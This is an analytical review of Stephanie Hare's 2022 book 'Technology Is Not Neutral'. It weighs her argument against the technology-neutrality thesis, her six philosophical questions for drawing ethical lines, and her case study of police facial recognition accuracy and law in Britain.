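# Stephanie Hare's Technology Is Not Neutral (2022): argument and reception

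## The book and its argument that technology is not neutral

Stephanie Hare's *Technology Is Not Neutral*, published by London Publishing Partnership on 22 February 2022, is a short introduction to the ethics of technology. Hare argues that the people who make, fund, sell and use a technology share responsibility for what it does.

Hare is an American historian and broadcaster who lives in Britain and has worked in the technology industry. In a March 2022 talk, also called *Technology is Not Neutral*, she described three years at the consultancy Accenture, a doctorate on a French war criminal, five years as a political-risk analyst at Oxford Analytica, and work at the data-analysis company Palantir from 2015 to 2017. She told Mike and Jas Breslin (2023), in the interview *Stephanie Hare*, that her thinking began in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked classified files of the US National Security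 Agency and she learned how far American companies were helping their government to spy. When colleagues in business repeatedly told her that they didn't do politics, she answered that "I'm neutral" is itself a political statement. The book's arguments grew out of those disagreements.

Hare's guiding question is how people can create and use technology to maximise benefits and minimise harms. The publisher's table of contents lists a chapter on neutrality, another on where to draw the line, case studies of facial recognition and pandemic apps, and a conclusion that calls for a culture of technology ethics.

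Praise for the book is plentiful and mostly promotional. The publisher prints endorsements from the astronomer Martin Rees, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others. Hare's *Bibliography for Technology Is Not Neutral* lists Rees and another endorser, Rob Chesnut, among the people she interviewed in 2020. Business of Software published its *Book Review* the week before Hare spoke at the company's conference. However, John Thornhill of the *Financial Times* chose the book for his summer 2022 technology list, and the paper's readers recommended it for a separate list. Sam Clark (2024) posted the readers' recommendation on the publisher's site under the title *Stephanie Hare's "Technology is Not Neutral" reviewed in the FT*. The book is on the syllabus at Harvard Law School, according to the Law Society of Scotland's speaker biography, *Dr Stephanie Hare*.

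The book has received little independent criticism. Two pieces engage with Hare's main claim: Sophie Taylor's *Book review* (2022) for the LSE Review of Books, and Timandra Harkness's *How Covid stole our privacy* (2022), an essay for the magazine UnHerd.

### The debate in Chapter 1

According to the neutrality thesis, a technology is neither good nor bad in itself, and people can judge only its use. Hare presents the dispute as a contest between two teams of well-known names. She told an audience in March 2022 that persuading readers was not the point, though her book's title takes a side.

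The chess champion Garry Kasparov argued that technology is neutral. He wrote in 2019 that it "amplifies us" and that "ethical AI is like ethical electricity". Hare illustrated his point with nuclear physics, which people can use to build a power station or a bomb. Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, compared machine learning to a steel mill when he defended the company's sale of facial recognition software to police forces. He said that some of the steel becomes incubators for babies and some becomes guns, and that society has to decide which uses to allow.

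Vogels's comparison is the weaker of the two. Steel leaves the mill with no particular purpose, whereas Amazon was selling the police a finished product for matching faces, which is closer to the incubator or the gun in his analogy than to the steel. Kasparov's version is stronger, but the philosopher Luciano Floridi answers it well in an essay on the site OEB Insights. Floridi argues that nuclear power's civilian and military uses are an empirical fact and don't make it neutral. Moral forces may be pulling a technology in opposite directions, so that it only appears neutral.

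Hare puts Kate Crawford, a scholar of AI and power, on the other team, which holds that technology is not neutral. In a 2018 lecture at the Royal Society, Crawford argued that engineers make moral choices at every stage, including when they choose a dataset or decide whether to audit an algorithm. Caroline Criado Perez, who wrote *Invisible Women*, points to products sized for men's hands, which are bigger on average than women's, and to speech recognition that makes more errors with women's voices, which is dangerous in an emergency room. The team's motto, "As we are designing the system, we are designing society," comes from Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web.

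Some people have taken both positions on whether technology is neutral. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 that no platform is neutral. By August he was saying that technology isn't good or bad, it just is. Hare leaned towards the view that technology is neutral when she started the book in 2019, but changed her mind while researching and writing it.

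Her own argument needs some reconstruction. Going by the talk, the interview and the passages that Taylor quotes, it has three premises:

1. *Choice.* Making a technology involves choices, about data, materials, size and customers, that could have gone otherwise.
2. *Distribution.* Those choices hand benefit, harm and power to some people and not to others.
3. *Responsibility.* Whoever makes such choices shares responsibility for the results.

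It follows that a company can't shift all moral responsibility to its customers by calling its product a tool. Hare extends this responsibility far down the supply chain. She told the Breslins that even the person who makes the chip inside a device should think about what the device ends up doing.

### What "not neutral" can mean

The phrase "technology is not neutral" can mean at least four things: that the object itself carries values, whoever uses it; that the designers' values shape the design process; that the technology's effects fall unevenly; or that it gives some people power over others. Philosophers often conflate such claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* warns that writers who call technologies "moral agents" frequently mean only that technologies carry values or shape what people do.

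Hare's examples support some of the four claims better than others. The datasets Crawford discusses support the claim about the design process, which hardly anyone disputes. The oversized products Criado Perez describes support the claim about effects, and they should trouble defenders of neutrality because the harm comes from ordinary use. When a phone is too big for a woman's hand, no one is misusing it, so the harm can't be blamed on a bad user.

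Hare's example of power is workplace surveillance software, which spread during the pandemic. She said managers use it to watch workers, never the reverse, and wondered how different the Enron scandal would have been if people had monitored the company's executives. But that thought experiment works only if the same sort of software could be used on executives, and a defender of neutrality would make the same point. The power belongs to whoever buys and controls the software, so a different owner would change who is watched.

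None of this quite reaches the claim that values sit in the object itself, though many readers will take the title that way.

### The fork, the spear and the shell

According to Taylor, Hare begins with a very broad idea of technology that includes both kitchen forks and forms of government. She then narrows it to what she calls the grey space, meaning technologies that change how people understand the world. Hare writes that forks and wheels matter, but they "do not alter our experience of being human" in the way that information and communication technologies do. In the talk, she illustrated the grey space with a 1999 television interview in which the interviewer, Jeremy Paxman, saw the internet as a new way of delivering content, while David Bowie insisted that it was going to change everything.

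Taylor finds the boundary ahistorical. She argues that wheels and forks have shaped people's ideas of time, culture and family, and that information technology literally depends on wheels, since the Enigma cipher machine needed them to work. She recommends the sociologist Susan Leigh Star, whose studies of infrastructure show that a wheel that is mundane to one person can be a means of communication for another. Floridi would agree with Taylor here, since he writes that even the choice between chopsticks and forks comes with some values attached.

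Taylor is right about the history, but Hare could concede it and keep the grey space as a decision about what to cover in a short book. The grey space is harder to defend if it is meant to separate technologies that aren't neutral from those that are. Somebody chose the fork's size, weight and material, and those choices suit some hands and cuisines better than others, so the premises about choice and distribution hold for forks too, though with lower stakes. If Hare agrees, the fork isn't neutral and the grey space only marks the cases that matter most. If she thinks the fork is neutral, her three premises aren't enough, and she needs another about technologies that change how people see the world.

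Her animal examples cause more difficulty. Hare contrasts chimpanzees, which hunt with spears, with hermit crabs, which protect themselves with other animals' shells. She considers the chimpanzees' use of spears an intelligent use of technology. She writes that the crab only follows its genetic coding, so it isn't responsible for its actions and its use of the shell is neutral. Taylor takes this to imply that a technology is neutral when no intelligence or intention lies behind its consequences. She objects that this restores a division between nature and culture that writers such as Donna Haraway have long challenged, and that it neglects accountability, which humans invented and can demand whatever anyone intended.

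The complaint about accountability is the serious one. Presumably no designer meant to make phones awkward for women; designers just took a man's hand as the default. If neutrality depended on intention, Criado Perez's examples would count as neutral and Hare would lose her best evidence.

The crab example also changes the meaning of "neutral". Under the neutrality thesis, the object is neutral and its use is open to judgement, but Hare calls the crab's *use* neutral because the crab can't answer for it. "Not neutral" then comes close to meaning "somebody is responsible", which makes the responsibility premise a definition rather than a step in the argument. The chimpanzee is a harder case for that premise than Hare may have wanted. It chooses to use a spear, which benefits it and harms its prey, yet few people would hold it morally responsible. Making a choice that harms someone isn't enough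 for responsibility, because the chooser must also be able to understand the choice and answer for it.

In *Technology and Neutrality*, Sybren Heyndels (2023) sets aside animal artifacts such as beaver dams because philosophers who debate neutrality care mainly about human technology. Hare could also have left them out with little loss.

### "Just a tool, after all"

Harkness accepts Hare's starting point but reaches almost the opposite conclusion. She agrees that a phone is never just an object, since it connects its owner to the world and also gives Apple access to that owner. In an example that supports Hare, she suggests that Apple might not have sold AirTags, its coin-sized tracking devices, in their present form if it had considered whether they would help stalkers as well as people who lose their keys.

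But Harkness argues that because technology is so thoroughly social, putting ethicists into development teams will never remove its dangers. In her view, people can no longer explain why a private life is valuable, and a technology company can't fix that. She also thinks governments proved during the pandemic that ethics can't restrain power. The appetite for technical fixes, she suggests, comes from a loss of trust in other people and a wish for machines to act like wise parents. She therefore concludes that "we do need to treat technology as just a tool, after all".

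As a description of technology, this would contradict everything Harkness had granted a few paragraphs earlier. It makes more sense as advice not to let devices make moral decisions for us, and Hare could agree with that. Their real disagreement is over how much designers can achieve. The AirTag counts against Harkness there, because by her own account a question before the launch might have changed the product. The title of her later book, *Technology Is Not the Problem*, which she discussed with Iona Italia (2024) in *The Problem Isn't Technology, It's Us*, suggests that she hasn't changed her view.

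### Pitt's defence and Winner's attack

Neither reviewer defends the neutrality thesis as philosophers formulate it. Few philosophers do either, and the Stanford Encyclopedia calls the opposing view the apparent majority position. The main exception is Joseph Pitt, in his 2014 paper "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill". Boaz Miller's *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021) sets out Pitt's argument in detail and then argues against it.

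Pitt defines a value as an endorsement of some preferred state of affairs that motivates people to act. If an artifact contained values, he argues, observers should be able to find them there. But when he looks for the builder's values in the drawings for a road bridge, he can find only a number for the height, and at the site itself, "I see bricks and stones and pavement". He argues that people also wouldn't agree on whose values they were looking at. His university's football stadium, for example, means prestige to the president and a possible career to the players. Pitt allows that engineers weigh values whenever they decide how much evidence of safety is enough. But so does everybody who decides anything, and he considers the claim that technology carries values true but trivial in that sense.

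This objection applies to the weakest part of Hare's argument, because her premise about choice, taken alone, is what Pitt calls trivial. Both want to stop people from shifting blame. Pitt fears that people who find values in machines will blame the machine for their own choices, while Hare fears that companies that call their machines neutral will blame the user. Miller remarks that each side can accuse the other of shifting blame, so the accusation can't settle whether technology is neutral.

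The classic case against neutrality is Langdon Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). By "politics" Winner means arrangements of power and authority. He thinks a design can settle a dispute within a community, and that some technologies require, or strongly favour, a particular political order. His famous example is Robert Moses, who built about two hundred low overpasses on Long Island, many with as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb, too low for twelve-foot buses. Following Moses's biographer Robert Caro, Winner argues that Moses wanted to keep poor and Black New Yorkers, who relied on public transport, away from the parkways and Jones Beach. Scholars including Bernward Joerges, in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, have disputed this history, and the case against neutrality should not rest on it.

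Winner's tomato harvester supports Hare's argument much better. Researchers at the University of California developed a machine that picks a row of tomatoes in a single pass and saves about five to seven dollars a ton. It cost more than $50,000, so it suited only very large farms. The number of growers fell from about four thousand in the early 1960s to about six hundred in 1973, while output rose. By the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. The harvester's size and price favoured one kind of farm over another before anyone used it, which is what the distribution premise asserts. Nobody misused the machine, and Winner stresses that nobody plotted the outcome.

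Pitt could reply that all of this happened in California's farm economy and none of it in the machine itself. Miller's answer is that values built into lasting objects outlive the decision to build them in, which he thinks is enough to make them more than trivial. Attitudes to race have changed a great deal since Moses's day, but his concrete structures remain, and the New York subway is still nearly impossible to adapt for disabled passengers. Miller also proposes a test, under which an artifact embodies a value if its function is value-laden, the function requires certain physical features, and those features have no other reasonable justification. The bars that stop homeless people from sleeping on city benches are a good candidate. Hare's phones aren't, since a bigger screen is a reasonable justification for a bigger phone. The test is only a sufficient condition, so the phones may still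 embody a value, but it can't establish that they do.

Heyndels thinks that Miller leaves untouched Pitt's central assumption that an artifact is only a physical object. Physics can describe a hammer's mass and shape, but judging a hammer to be bad requires knowing what hammers are for. Heyndels argues that people can investigate the functions of artifacts, much as biologists investigate what a heart is for, and identify values through those functions. He includes harmful functions that nobody intended, so the phones may count as value-laden after all. This seems a better reply to Pitt than Miller's. Pitt asks what colour values are and how much they weigh, but that standard would also rule out functions, and without those engineers could hardly describe their own products.

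Even so, the reply supports a weaker claim than Hare's title makes. Heyndels treats the neutrality thesis as the claim that no artifact *can* embody moral values. A single counterexample, even an imaginary one, refutes that claim, but any number of other artifacts might still be neutral. Thornhill, recommending the book in the *Financial Times*, wrote that technology is "rarely" neutral, which fits the evidence better than the title does.

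### The weakest premise

The choice premise is close to undeniable. The distribution premise needs evidence case by case, and the harvester is a good example of how to supply it. The responsibility premise is the weak one. Philosophers usually hold a person responsible only if that person was free to act, knew enough and helped to cause the outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, individual engineers often don't meet these conditions because managers and markets limit their freedom, some harms are very hard to predict, and a long chain of research and development separates their work from its results. Political theorists call the general difficulty the problem of many hands. It is acute for a chip maker whose product may go into a hospital monitor or a missile.

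Hare once worked in Palantir's London office, and she says that when she joined she didn't know about the company's work with the US immigration agency ICE. Her labour contributed something to the firm, but it would be harsh to blame her for a contract she had never heard of. She thinks an employee who finds out must decide whether to protest or leave. That is reasonable, and it makes responsibility depend on what employees know and whether they have another job to go to. An executive who approves a sale to the police bears far more responsibility than the person who soldered the circuit board, and saying that they "share" it obscures the difference.

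The premise is easier to defend as a duty to look ahead than as a way to assign blame. Several philosophers of engineering, including Michael Davis, defend a forward-looking idea of responsibility, which matches Hare's request that the chip maker think about the device's eventual use. This idea doesn't settle who should act when many people have considered a harm but none of them has the authority to stop it. For such cases, the Stanford Encyclopedia suggests redesigning the institutions in which those people work.

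## Six branches of philosophy and the problem of drawing the line

A duty to look ahead is useful only if people know what to look for. Hare's second chapter offers six questions, one from each of what she considers the main branches of philosophy. The questions below adapt the chapter headings on facial recognition in the publisher's table of contents to fit any technology.

| Branch | What philosophers study in it | Hare's question |
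|---|---|---|
| Metaphysics | What exists, and what kind of thing it is | What is this technology? |
| Epistemology | Knowledge, and how people come to have it | How can we learn about it? |
| Logic | Which conclusions follow from which premises | How do we know what we know? |
| Political philosophy | How people ought to live together, and who may hold power over whom | How does it affect power? |
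| Aesthetics | Beauty, art and the experience of them | What is our experience of it? |
| Ethics | Right and wrong, good and bad | Is it good or bad? |

### Six questions about a monitoring program

Suppose a company is considering buying a program that counts its remote staff's keystrokes, captures their screens every few minutes and turns the results into a daily productivity score.

Hare told Breslin and Breslin that metaphysics, in her method, means clarifying the purpose and what is in and out of scope. The seller calls the program a productivity tool, but it records typing and stores screenshots of whatever employees had open, such as bank statements and messages to their doctors. If the company only wants to stop people from stealing files, it doesn't need the score.

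The managers' epistemological task is to find out how the program works. They can read the documentation, run the program on their own laptops and talk to people who already work under it. They may discover that the seller won't explain how the program calculates the score. They then need logic to interpret the results. If scores rise by 15% in the first month, it doesn't follow that anyone got more done. Staff may be typing more because they know typing counts, while someone who spent the morning on the phone calming a customer appears idle.

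Epistemology and logic overlap here. Most philosophers would assign the question "How do we know what we know?" to epistemology, and a reader could easily answer it under both branches. It helps to use epistemology to ask where the evidence comes from and who can access it, and logic to ask whether the conclusion follows from the evidence.

The political question is who watches whom, and whether anybody can refuse. In Oversharing's *Stephanie Hare on the 'wicked problem' of technology ethics*, a 2022 interview, Hare discussed gig workers who must send a selfie before they can start a shift. She said this was "not a choice at all", since the alternative is to go unpaid. She also said that employers often introduce such systems as voluntary and later make them compulsory. The company should therefore ask whether an employee could decline the program and keep the job.

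Of the six branches, Hare broadens aesthetics the most. Sanson's *Brief Overview of the Areas of Philosophy* defines it as the study of beauty and the arts, but Hare also includes how a phone sits in the hand. Here, aesthetics would cover questions that designers would call user research: what a day under the program is like, whether people can tell when it is capturing their screens, and whether they start nudging the mouse during lunch.

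By the time the managers reach ethics, their question has narrowed from whether surveillance is wrong in general to whether they should use a measure of typing to discipline people who can't refuse to be monitored.

### When ethical argument stalls

Hare goes beyond ethics for a practical reason. In SuperDataScience's October 2025 podcast *Global Issues Accelerated by AI (with Solutions)*, she compared philosophy to a Swiss army knife, with ethics as the corkscrew. If ethics isn't helping her with a problem, she tries the other five tools. She also thinks most people in American technology companies have never taken a philosophy class, unlike the French, who all study it at school.

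Many disputes that look ethical are partly about facts, and metaphysics, epistemology and logic are useful for identifying the factual part. Two managers considering the monitoring program, for example, may never agree on whether counting keystrokes is disrespectful, but they may well agree that it is a poor measure of work, and that is enough to stop the purchase.

The method helps less when the facts are settled. If the score were accurate and the staff still hated it, the managers would face the same problem they started with. Political philosophy and aesthetics might not help either, because, as Sanson notes, philosophers often group both with ethics under value theory. People who disagree about what matters will probably still disagree in each of these branches.

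### The guiding question in numbers

Hare uses all six questions to address her guiding question, how to maximise benefits and minimise harms. The reviewer for Business of Software traced that guiding question to utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one with the best total consequences, and noted that it suits an industry that prizes scale well. The reviewer also warned that something good for 80% of the world's population is not good for the other 1.6 billion people.

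That example doesn't count against Hare as it stands, since people who get nothing from a product aren't necessarily harmed by it. But suppose they are. Of 8 billion people, 6.4 billion each gain one unit of wellbeing and the other 1.6 billion each lose *h* units. The total, in billions of units, is 6.4 − 1.6*h*, which is positive whenever *h* is less than 4. If each loser loses three units, there is still a net gain of 1.6 billion units. If the winners make up 99% of the population, the threshold rises from 4 to 99. The more people a product benefits, the more this rule allows it to harm each of the others.

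A utilitarian would reply that the theory requires the best available option, not just a positive total, so a company that could spare the 1.6 billion people at a small loss to everyone else would have to do it. That is a good answer when everyone else would lose only a little from a redesign. When they would lose more, the two halves of Hare's question conflict. With *h* at 3, the product above produces a net 1.6 billion units, while a rival that gives everybody a tenth of a unit and harms no one produces 0.8 billion. Someone maximising the total would choose the first product and someone minimising harm would choose the rival, and Hare's formula doesn't settle which of them is right.

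Hare accepts the utilitarian label. She told SuperDataScience that her question is more realistic than "first do no harm", because achieving something good requires some harm. But she also wants the people affected to take part in the decision, with knowledge and consent. If she means consent strictly, her position is no longer utilitarian, since people who stand to lose three units and gain nothing have no reason to agree.

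The six questions partly address this problem. In *Navigating a way through the ethical maze of new technologies* (2022), the peace group Drone Wars found them useful for analysing who benefits and who loses. Asking about power and experience should draw attention to the 1.6 billion, provided that the company asks them as well as its customers. The Ethics Centre's *Principles for Good Technology* (2019) similarly warns designers not to dismiss some groups as "edge cases".

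The six questions can help people notice a minority, but they don't protect it. They don't settle how much a minority's loss should weigh, or which losses no gain to the majority could justify. A right would set such a limit, and Hare does care about rights. In Carnegie Council's *Keeping Tech Ethics Grounded*, an interview from late 2023, she named privacy, civil liberties and human rights as her main concerns, particularly for children, women and groups shut out of power. Her guiding question would be better if it were about maximising benefits within limits of that kind. But someone would then have to define those limits, which Hare holds back from doing.

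### Drawing the line

Chapter 2 begins with people who have faced the problem before. Hare said in her March 2022 talk that it runs from the Manhattan Project through the Vietnam War to the present, and looks at how scientists responded when governments turned their work into weapons. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who designed a prototype automatic anti-aircraft gun during the Second World War, is a good example. Technology and Society's *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies* recounts his January 1947 letter to the *Atlantic Monthly*, in which he wrote that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki scientists had to reconsider their custom of giving information to anyone who asked.

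Wiener drew a line for himself, but drawing one for a government is much harder. In June 1945 a group of Manhattan Project scientists led by James Franck urged the United States not to use the bomb on Japan without warning, but two months later the United States did so. The precedent shows that technical people can foresee a harm and warn of it clearly, but that their warning may change nothing if somebody else has the authority to decide.

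Companies have a different problem, because they often do have the authority to draw the line. Business of Software recalled that Eric Schmidt, who was running Google at the time, said in 2010 that company policy was to get right up to "the creepy line" but not cross it. Google was deciding for itself where the line was and whether it had crossed it.

Taylor reports that Hare prefers to ask how people draw the line, how they and others can test it, who draws it, and who decides that someone has crossed it. She won't say where the line should be. In the talk, she said that a book that told readers what is ethical would be "an absolute failure", since people have different positions, constraints and goals, and each generation redraws the line.

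In interviews, Hare has suggested asking whether you would be proud if your grandchildren or an investigative reporter learned what you had done. In *I’m way more into prevention than cure* (Tarran, 2023), her advice to technologists is to "show your work" by writing down their principles and the circumstances of a decision. This advice comes from her research on a French civil servant and war criminal who said that he had only followed orders. France promoted him after the war but tried him in his old age, once its values had changed. Later generations may still disapprove of a decision, but a record helps them tell whether the person made a mistake or didn't care.

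Hare does draw lines when she discusses regulation, though. She told SuperDataScience that the law should not regulate forks but should forbid stabbing people with them, and that such rules should be few, clear and easy to enforce. This is sensible, but close to the neutrality thesis she rejects. Her host pointed out that Britain regulates knives. She had already allowed for exceptions in her conversation with Tarran, noting that governments regulate nuclear and human genetic technologies directly. She gives no rule for the hard cases that fall between those technologies and forks.

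### Taylor's objections

Taylor calls Hare's refusal to say where the line lies "pragmatic and nuanced", but she worries that it leaves readers unsure how to make decisions. Hare replies that different people will reasonably decide differently, but a standard she set herself weakens this reply. She told Oversharing that it drives her nuts when a writer takes on a tough topic and concludes that it's complicated, because some people have to decide whether to build, buy or invest. She meets that standard in the book's title but not in Chapter 2. Readers would have learned more about using the six questions if she had reasoned through a few cases to verdicts they could challenge, instead of staying neutral.

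Taylor also argues that existing power relations determine who gets to draw the line, and she recommends Sasha Costanza-Chock's *Design Justice* and Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein's *Data Feminism* for practical advice on challenging them. Hare does address power, which is one of her six questions, and she would like to see more monitoring of senior executives and officials. But Taylor's objection mostly stands, because a junior employee who works through all six questions and finds that a product is harmful can argue against it but can't block it.

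The complaint that the book is Western-centric is harder to answer. Taylor says it looks beyond the West only to raise fears about China's use of technology to reshape ethical norms, though Western countries use technology as soft power too. Hare has since said she wanted to ask how people from Chinese, Russian or African traditions would approach a problem, and she told the Carnegie Council she wondered whether people in Peru or Kenya would frame the debate in the same way. Those are good questions, but she interviews no Chinese or Kenyan thinkers. She has a better defence for her British case studies, which she chose because readers hear the same American stories over and over.

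Taylor's last point is that Hare neglects ethics washing, the use of ethical talk as publicity. Hare gave the Carnegie Council a useful test for it. She said that companies offering principles, guidelines or ethics committees are offering an umbrella in a hurricane, and that people should ask whether anything new would let them hold someone liable. This is her best answer to Taylor, although it came after the book. She also told Oversharing, in advice to start-ups, that ethics can be a selling point. That advice sits awkwardly with her test, because companies are tempted to fake ethics when it helps them sell.

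### Wicked problems and brownies

Hare began with a list of proposals to evaluate, but while writing she came to see technology ethics as a wicked problem. Such a problem has many causes and no final solution, and each attempted remedy can create new problems. The planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber made the term well known in a 1973 paper, and Hare picked it up from a friend's manuscript on electricity grids. She contrasts wicked problems with baking brownies, which anyone can do in 40 minutes by following the steps. She doesn't think the difficulty excuses anyone from acting.

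Rittel and Webber also argued that planners can't learn by trial and error on wicked problems, because every attempt, such as building a motorway, has consequences that they can't undo. This is awkward for Hare, who tells technologists to assume that they will get things wrong and to design systems that catch mistakes early. Her advice suits software that a company can withdraw, but it is less useful once someone has stolen the monitoring program's screenshots.

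The label can also make technology ethics sound more hopeless than it is. Hare recommends the British government's published guidance on making websites accessible to disabled people, a set of steps that any company can follow. A checklist like this works well for many problems in technology ethics.

She is still "a big fan of checklists", as she told Tarran, and her book includes a list of questions she compiled over 25 years. But she dislikes it when a company hands the list to one team, which completes it once a quarter while everyone else is excused. She wants a culture of technology ethics instead, in which everyone who builds, funds, buys or uses technology watches for harms and speaks up. She gave the example of a North Sea oil rig, where even a worker on their first day has to report hazards because everyone's life depends on it.

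The comparison with oil rigs makes technology companies look better than they are. Workers on a rig share the danger, so they have a strong reason to welcome a warning. The people harmed by a monitoring program usually don't work for the company that makes it, and that company may lose a sale because of a warning. Hare described how employers use mortgages, children and non-disclosure agreements to keep people quiet. The rigs' safety culture also came partly from regulation. After the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required operators to submit a detailed safety case for each installation.

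Hare calls laws necessary but insufficient. Legislatures take years to pass them, regulators rarely impose the largest fines, and rich companies treat the fines they do pay as a cost of business. She thinks a culture that stops people from building harmful products would act faster. That is plausible for companies that already have such a culture. Other companies would have to create one, and when Tarran asked what that would take, she answered accountability. She said that technology executives have never really had to answer for what they built, and that the worst that usually happens to them is a generous payoff.

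### An oath that nobody can enforce

The book's conclusion asks whether technologists need a Hippocratic oath. In October 2025, Hare told SuperDataScience that she likes the idea "precisely because it isn't enforceable". She sees an oath as a sign of joining a community with a purpose larger than profit, and she doesn't want a law that stops people from coding until they have sworn it. Her inspiration was the medical profession's reckoning after the Second World War, when the world learned how many doctors had taken part in Nazi murder.

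Hare gives the first line of the medical oath as "first do no harm", but a physician writing in KevinMD's *Hippocratic oath for technology* (2018) points out that those words aren't in the oath most doctors take. TIME's *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say* makes the same assumption as Hare.

A bigger weakness in the comparison with medicine is that medicine doesn't rely only on an oath, which may be unenforceable. It also has licences, disciplinary boards and malpractice suits, and at Nuremberg it had a criminal trial. In the same interview, Hare cites board certification as a reason to trust doctors and describes regulation as an accountability mechanism. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, extends the analogy by proposing that AI engineers should have to meet professional standards, as doctors do. She discussed the proposal with Hendrix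 (2024) in *A Hippocratic Oath for AI*.

Hare has a fair reason to resist licensing. Anyone with a laptop can write software, and a licence requirement would shut out amateurs and self-taught programmers whose work harms nobody. A voluntary oath is easy to adopt, and a nervous engineer might cite it when objecting to a manager's plan. It is compatible with her complaint about executives as long as the law deals with them and the oath is an extra for everyone else.

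On its own, it would fail the test she gave the Carnegie Council, because breaking a promise of this kind gives nobody grounds to sue. It would also most influence conscientious people, who need it least. The executives she worries about could sign it at no risk, and their companies could then advertise that they had signed.

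## The two case studies: facial recognition and pandemic apps

In her March 2022 talk, Hare described the two case studies as a demo of her method. Judging by the table of contents, only Chapter 3, on facial recognition, uses the six questions as its headings, so it is the better chapter for assessing how useful they are.

### One face or many

The metaphysical question is what facial recognition is. The term covers two tasks, verification and identification, which people often fail to distinguish in public arguments. Verification compares a face with one stored image, as when a phone unlocks, while identification compares it with many to find out whose it is. In both cases the software turns each face into a list of numbers, scores how alike two lists are, and reports a match if the score passes a threshold that somebody has chosen.

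Hare's example of verification is the selfie check for gig workers, for which Uber stored its drivers' face data. Drivers at least know the check is happening, but they can lose their income when it fails. In 2024 Uber Eats paid a settlement to Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier in England who had lost access to the app after failed selfie checks.

Her example of identification is Clearview AI, an American company that had copied more than 20 billion face images from the internet by 2022 and sold searches of them, mostly to US police. Hardly anyone in the database knew about it. Hare told Oversharing that asking Clearview to delete a photo was like locking the stable door after the horse had bolted, because the company had already built its tool. The UK's data protection regulator fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022, less than half of the £17 million it first threatened. The company was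 still fighting the fine four years later. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports Clearview's arguments that its technology doesn't monitor behaviour and that an order to delete its data could end its business.

Police use identification in two ways. In live facial recognition, cameras scan passers-by and alert officers when someone resembles a person on a watchlist. In a retrospective search, an investigator compares a picture from a crime scene with a database of custody photographs. The evidence on accuracy differs greatly between the two.

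### What the tests found

Hare worries that facial recognition makes more errors with darker skin and that these errors lead to wrongful arrests, and she had good reason to when she wrote the book. Her bibliography includes Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray's independent 2019 report on trials by London's Metropolitan Police. They could verify only 8 of 42 live matches as correct.

Live systems have become much more accurate since then. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the Met's software at the match threshold the force was using. With 10,000 faces on the watchlist, the system wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000 and detected 89% of the people it was meant to find. With 1,000 faces, false alerts fell to about one in 60,000, because a shorter watchlist contains fewer potential lookalikes. In the year to September 2025, the Met reported scanning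 about three million faces and receiving roughly 2,000 alerts, ten of which were false.

Eight of those ten false alerts were for Black people. Ten is a tiny sample, but chance alone is unlikely to explain this. Even if 40% of the people scanned had been Black, eight or more of the ten would have been Black only about once in 80 such years. The cause could be the software or a watchlist with a large share of Black faces, which would include more people a Black passer-by could be mistaken for.

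The results for retrospective searches are worse. In December 2025 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, published the laboratory's tests of the software used with the national police database. At one setting, the software produced false matches in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people (9.9% for Black women). In November 2026 the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced a replacement that it described as highly accurate and free of bias, but forces can't start introducing it until 2027. Hare's concern about skin colour was therefore justified for the tool British detectives were using more than three years after her book came out.

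### False alerts in a crowd of 100,000

The section on logic concerns what people can infer from figures like these. A false-alert rate of one in 6,000 sounds as though almost every alert must be right, but that doesn't follow. Suppose that *N* people pass a camera and *W* of them are on the watchlist. If the system wrongly flags a share *f* of everyone else and detects a share *d* of the wanted people, then

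share of alerts that are wrong = *f*(*N* − *W*) ÷ [*f*(*N* − *W*) + *dW*].

The table takes a crowd of 100,000 and assumes that the system detects 90% of the wanted people.

| False-alert rate | Innocent people flagged | Share of alerts wrong if 40 wanted people pass | Share wrong if 5 pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 74% | 96% |
| 1 in 6,000 | 17 | 32% | 79% |
| 1 in 300,000 | 0.3 | 1% | 7% |

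The bottom row is close to the rate the Met reported for 2024–25. On the number of wanted people, SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) gives figures from Croydon in south London, where the Met fixed cameras to street furniture for six months. More than 470,000 people passed them and police made 173 arrests, or about 37 per 100,000. That is near the 40 in the table, though a correct alert doesn't always end in an arrest.

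At the Met's current rate, most live alerts are right, so the familiar warning that nearly all are wrong no longer applies in London. It could apply again if a force lowered the threshold or put its cameras where few wanted people go. In a retrospective search, the software can return the closest lookalikes even when the culprit isn't in the database, and a detective may then treat the top result as a suspect. After such a search in 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he hadn't committed.

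### Power and the law

Hare uses political philosophy to ask how facial recognition affects power. She told Oversharing that this is "not equal opportunity surveillance", because the police use it on everyone else. When she wrote, it was unclear whether the law restrains the police, and it is still only partly clear.

In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The next big challenge failed in April 2026, when the High Court held that the Metropolitan Police's policy complied with the rights to privacy, expression and assembly. According to the law firm CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*, Shaun Thompson, a community worker, brought the case with Silkie Carlo of the campaign group Big Brother Watch after the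 system misidentified him as his brother, who was on a watchlist.

The ruling is narrower than the headlines suggested. CMS notes that the claimants didn't argue that the technology was inherently unlawful, only that the policy left officers too much discretion. The judges described the risk of racial discrimination as "no more than faintly asserted", according to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*. That comment concerns how the claimants argued their case and doesn't establish that the system treats everyone equally. The claimants planned to appeal, Starkey (2026) reported on the day of the ruling in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*.

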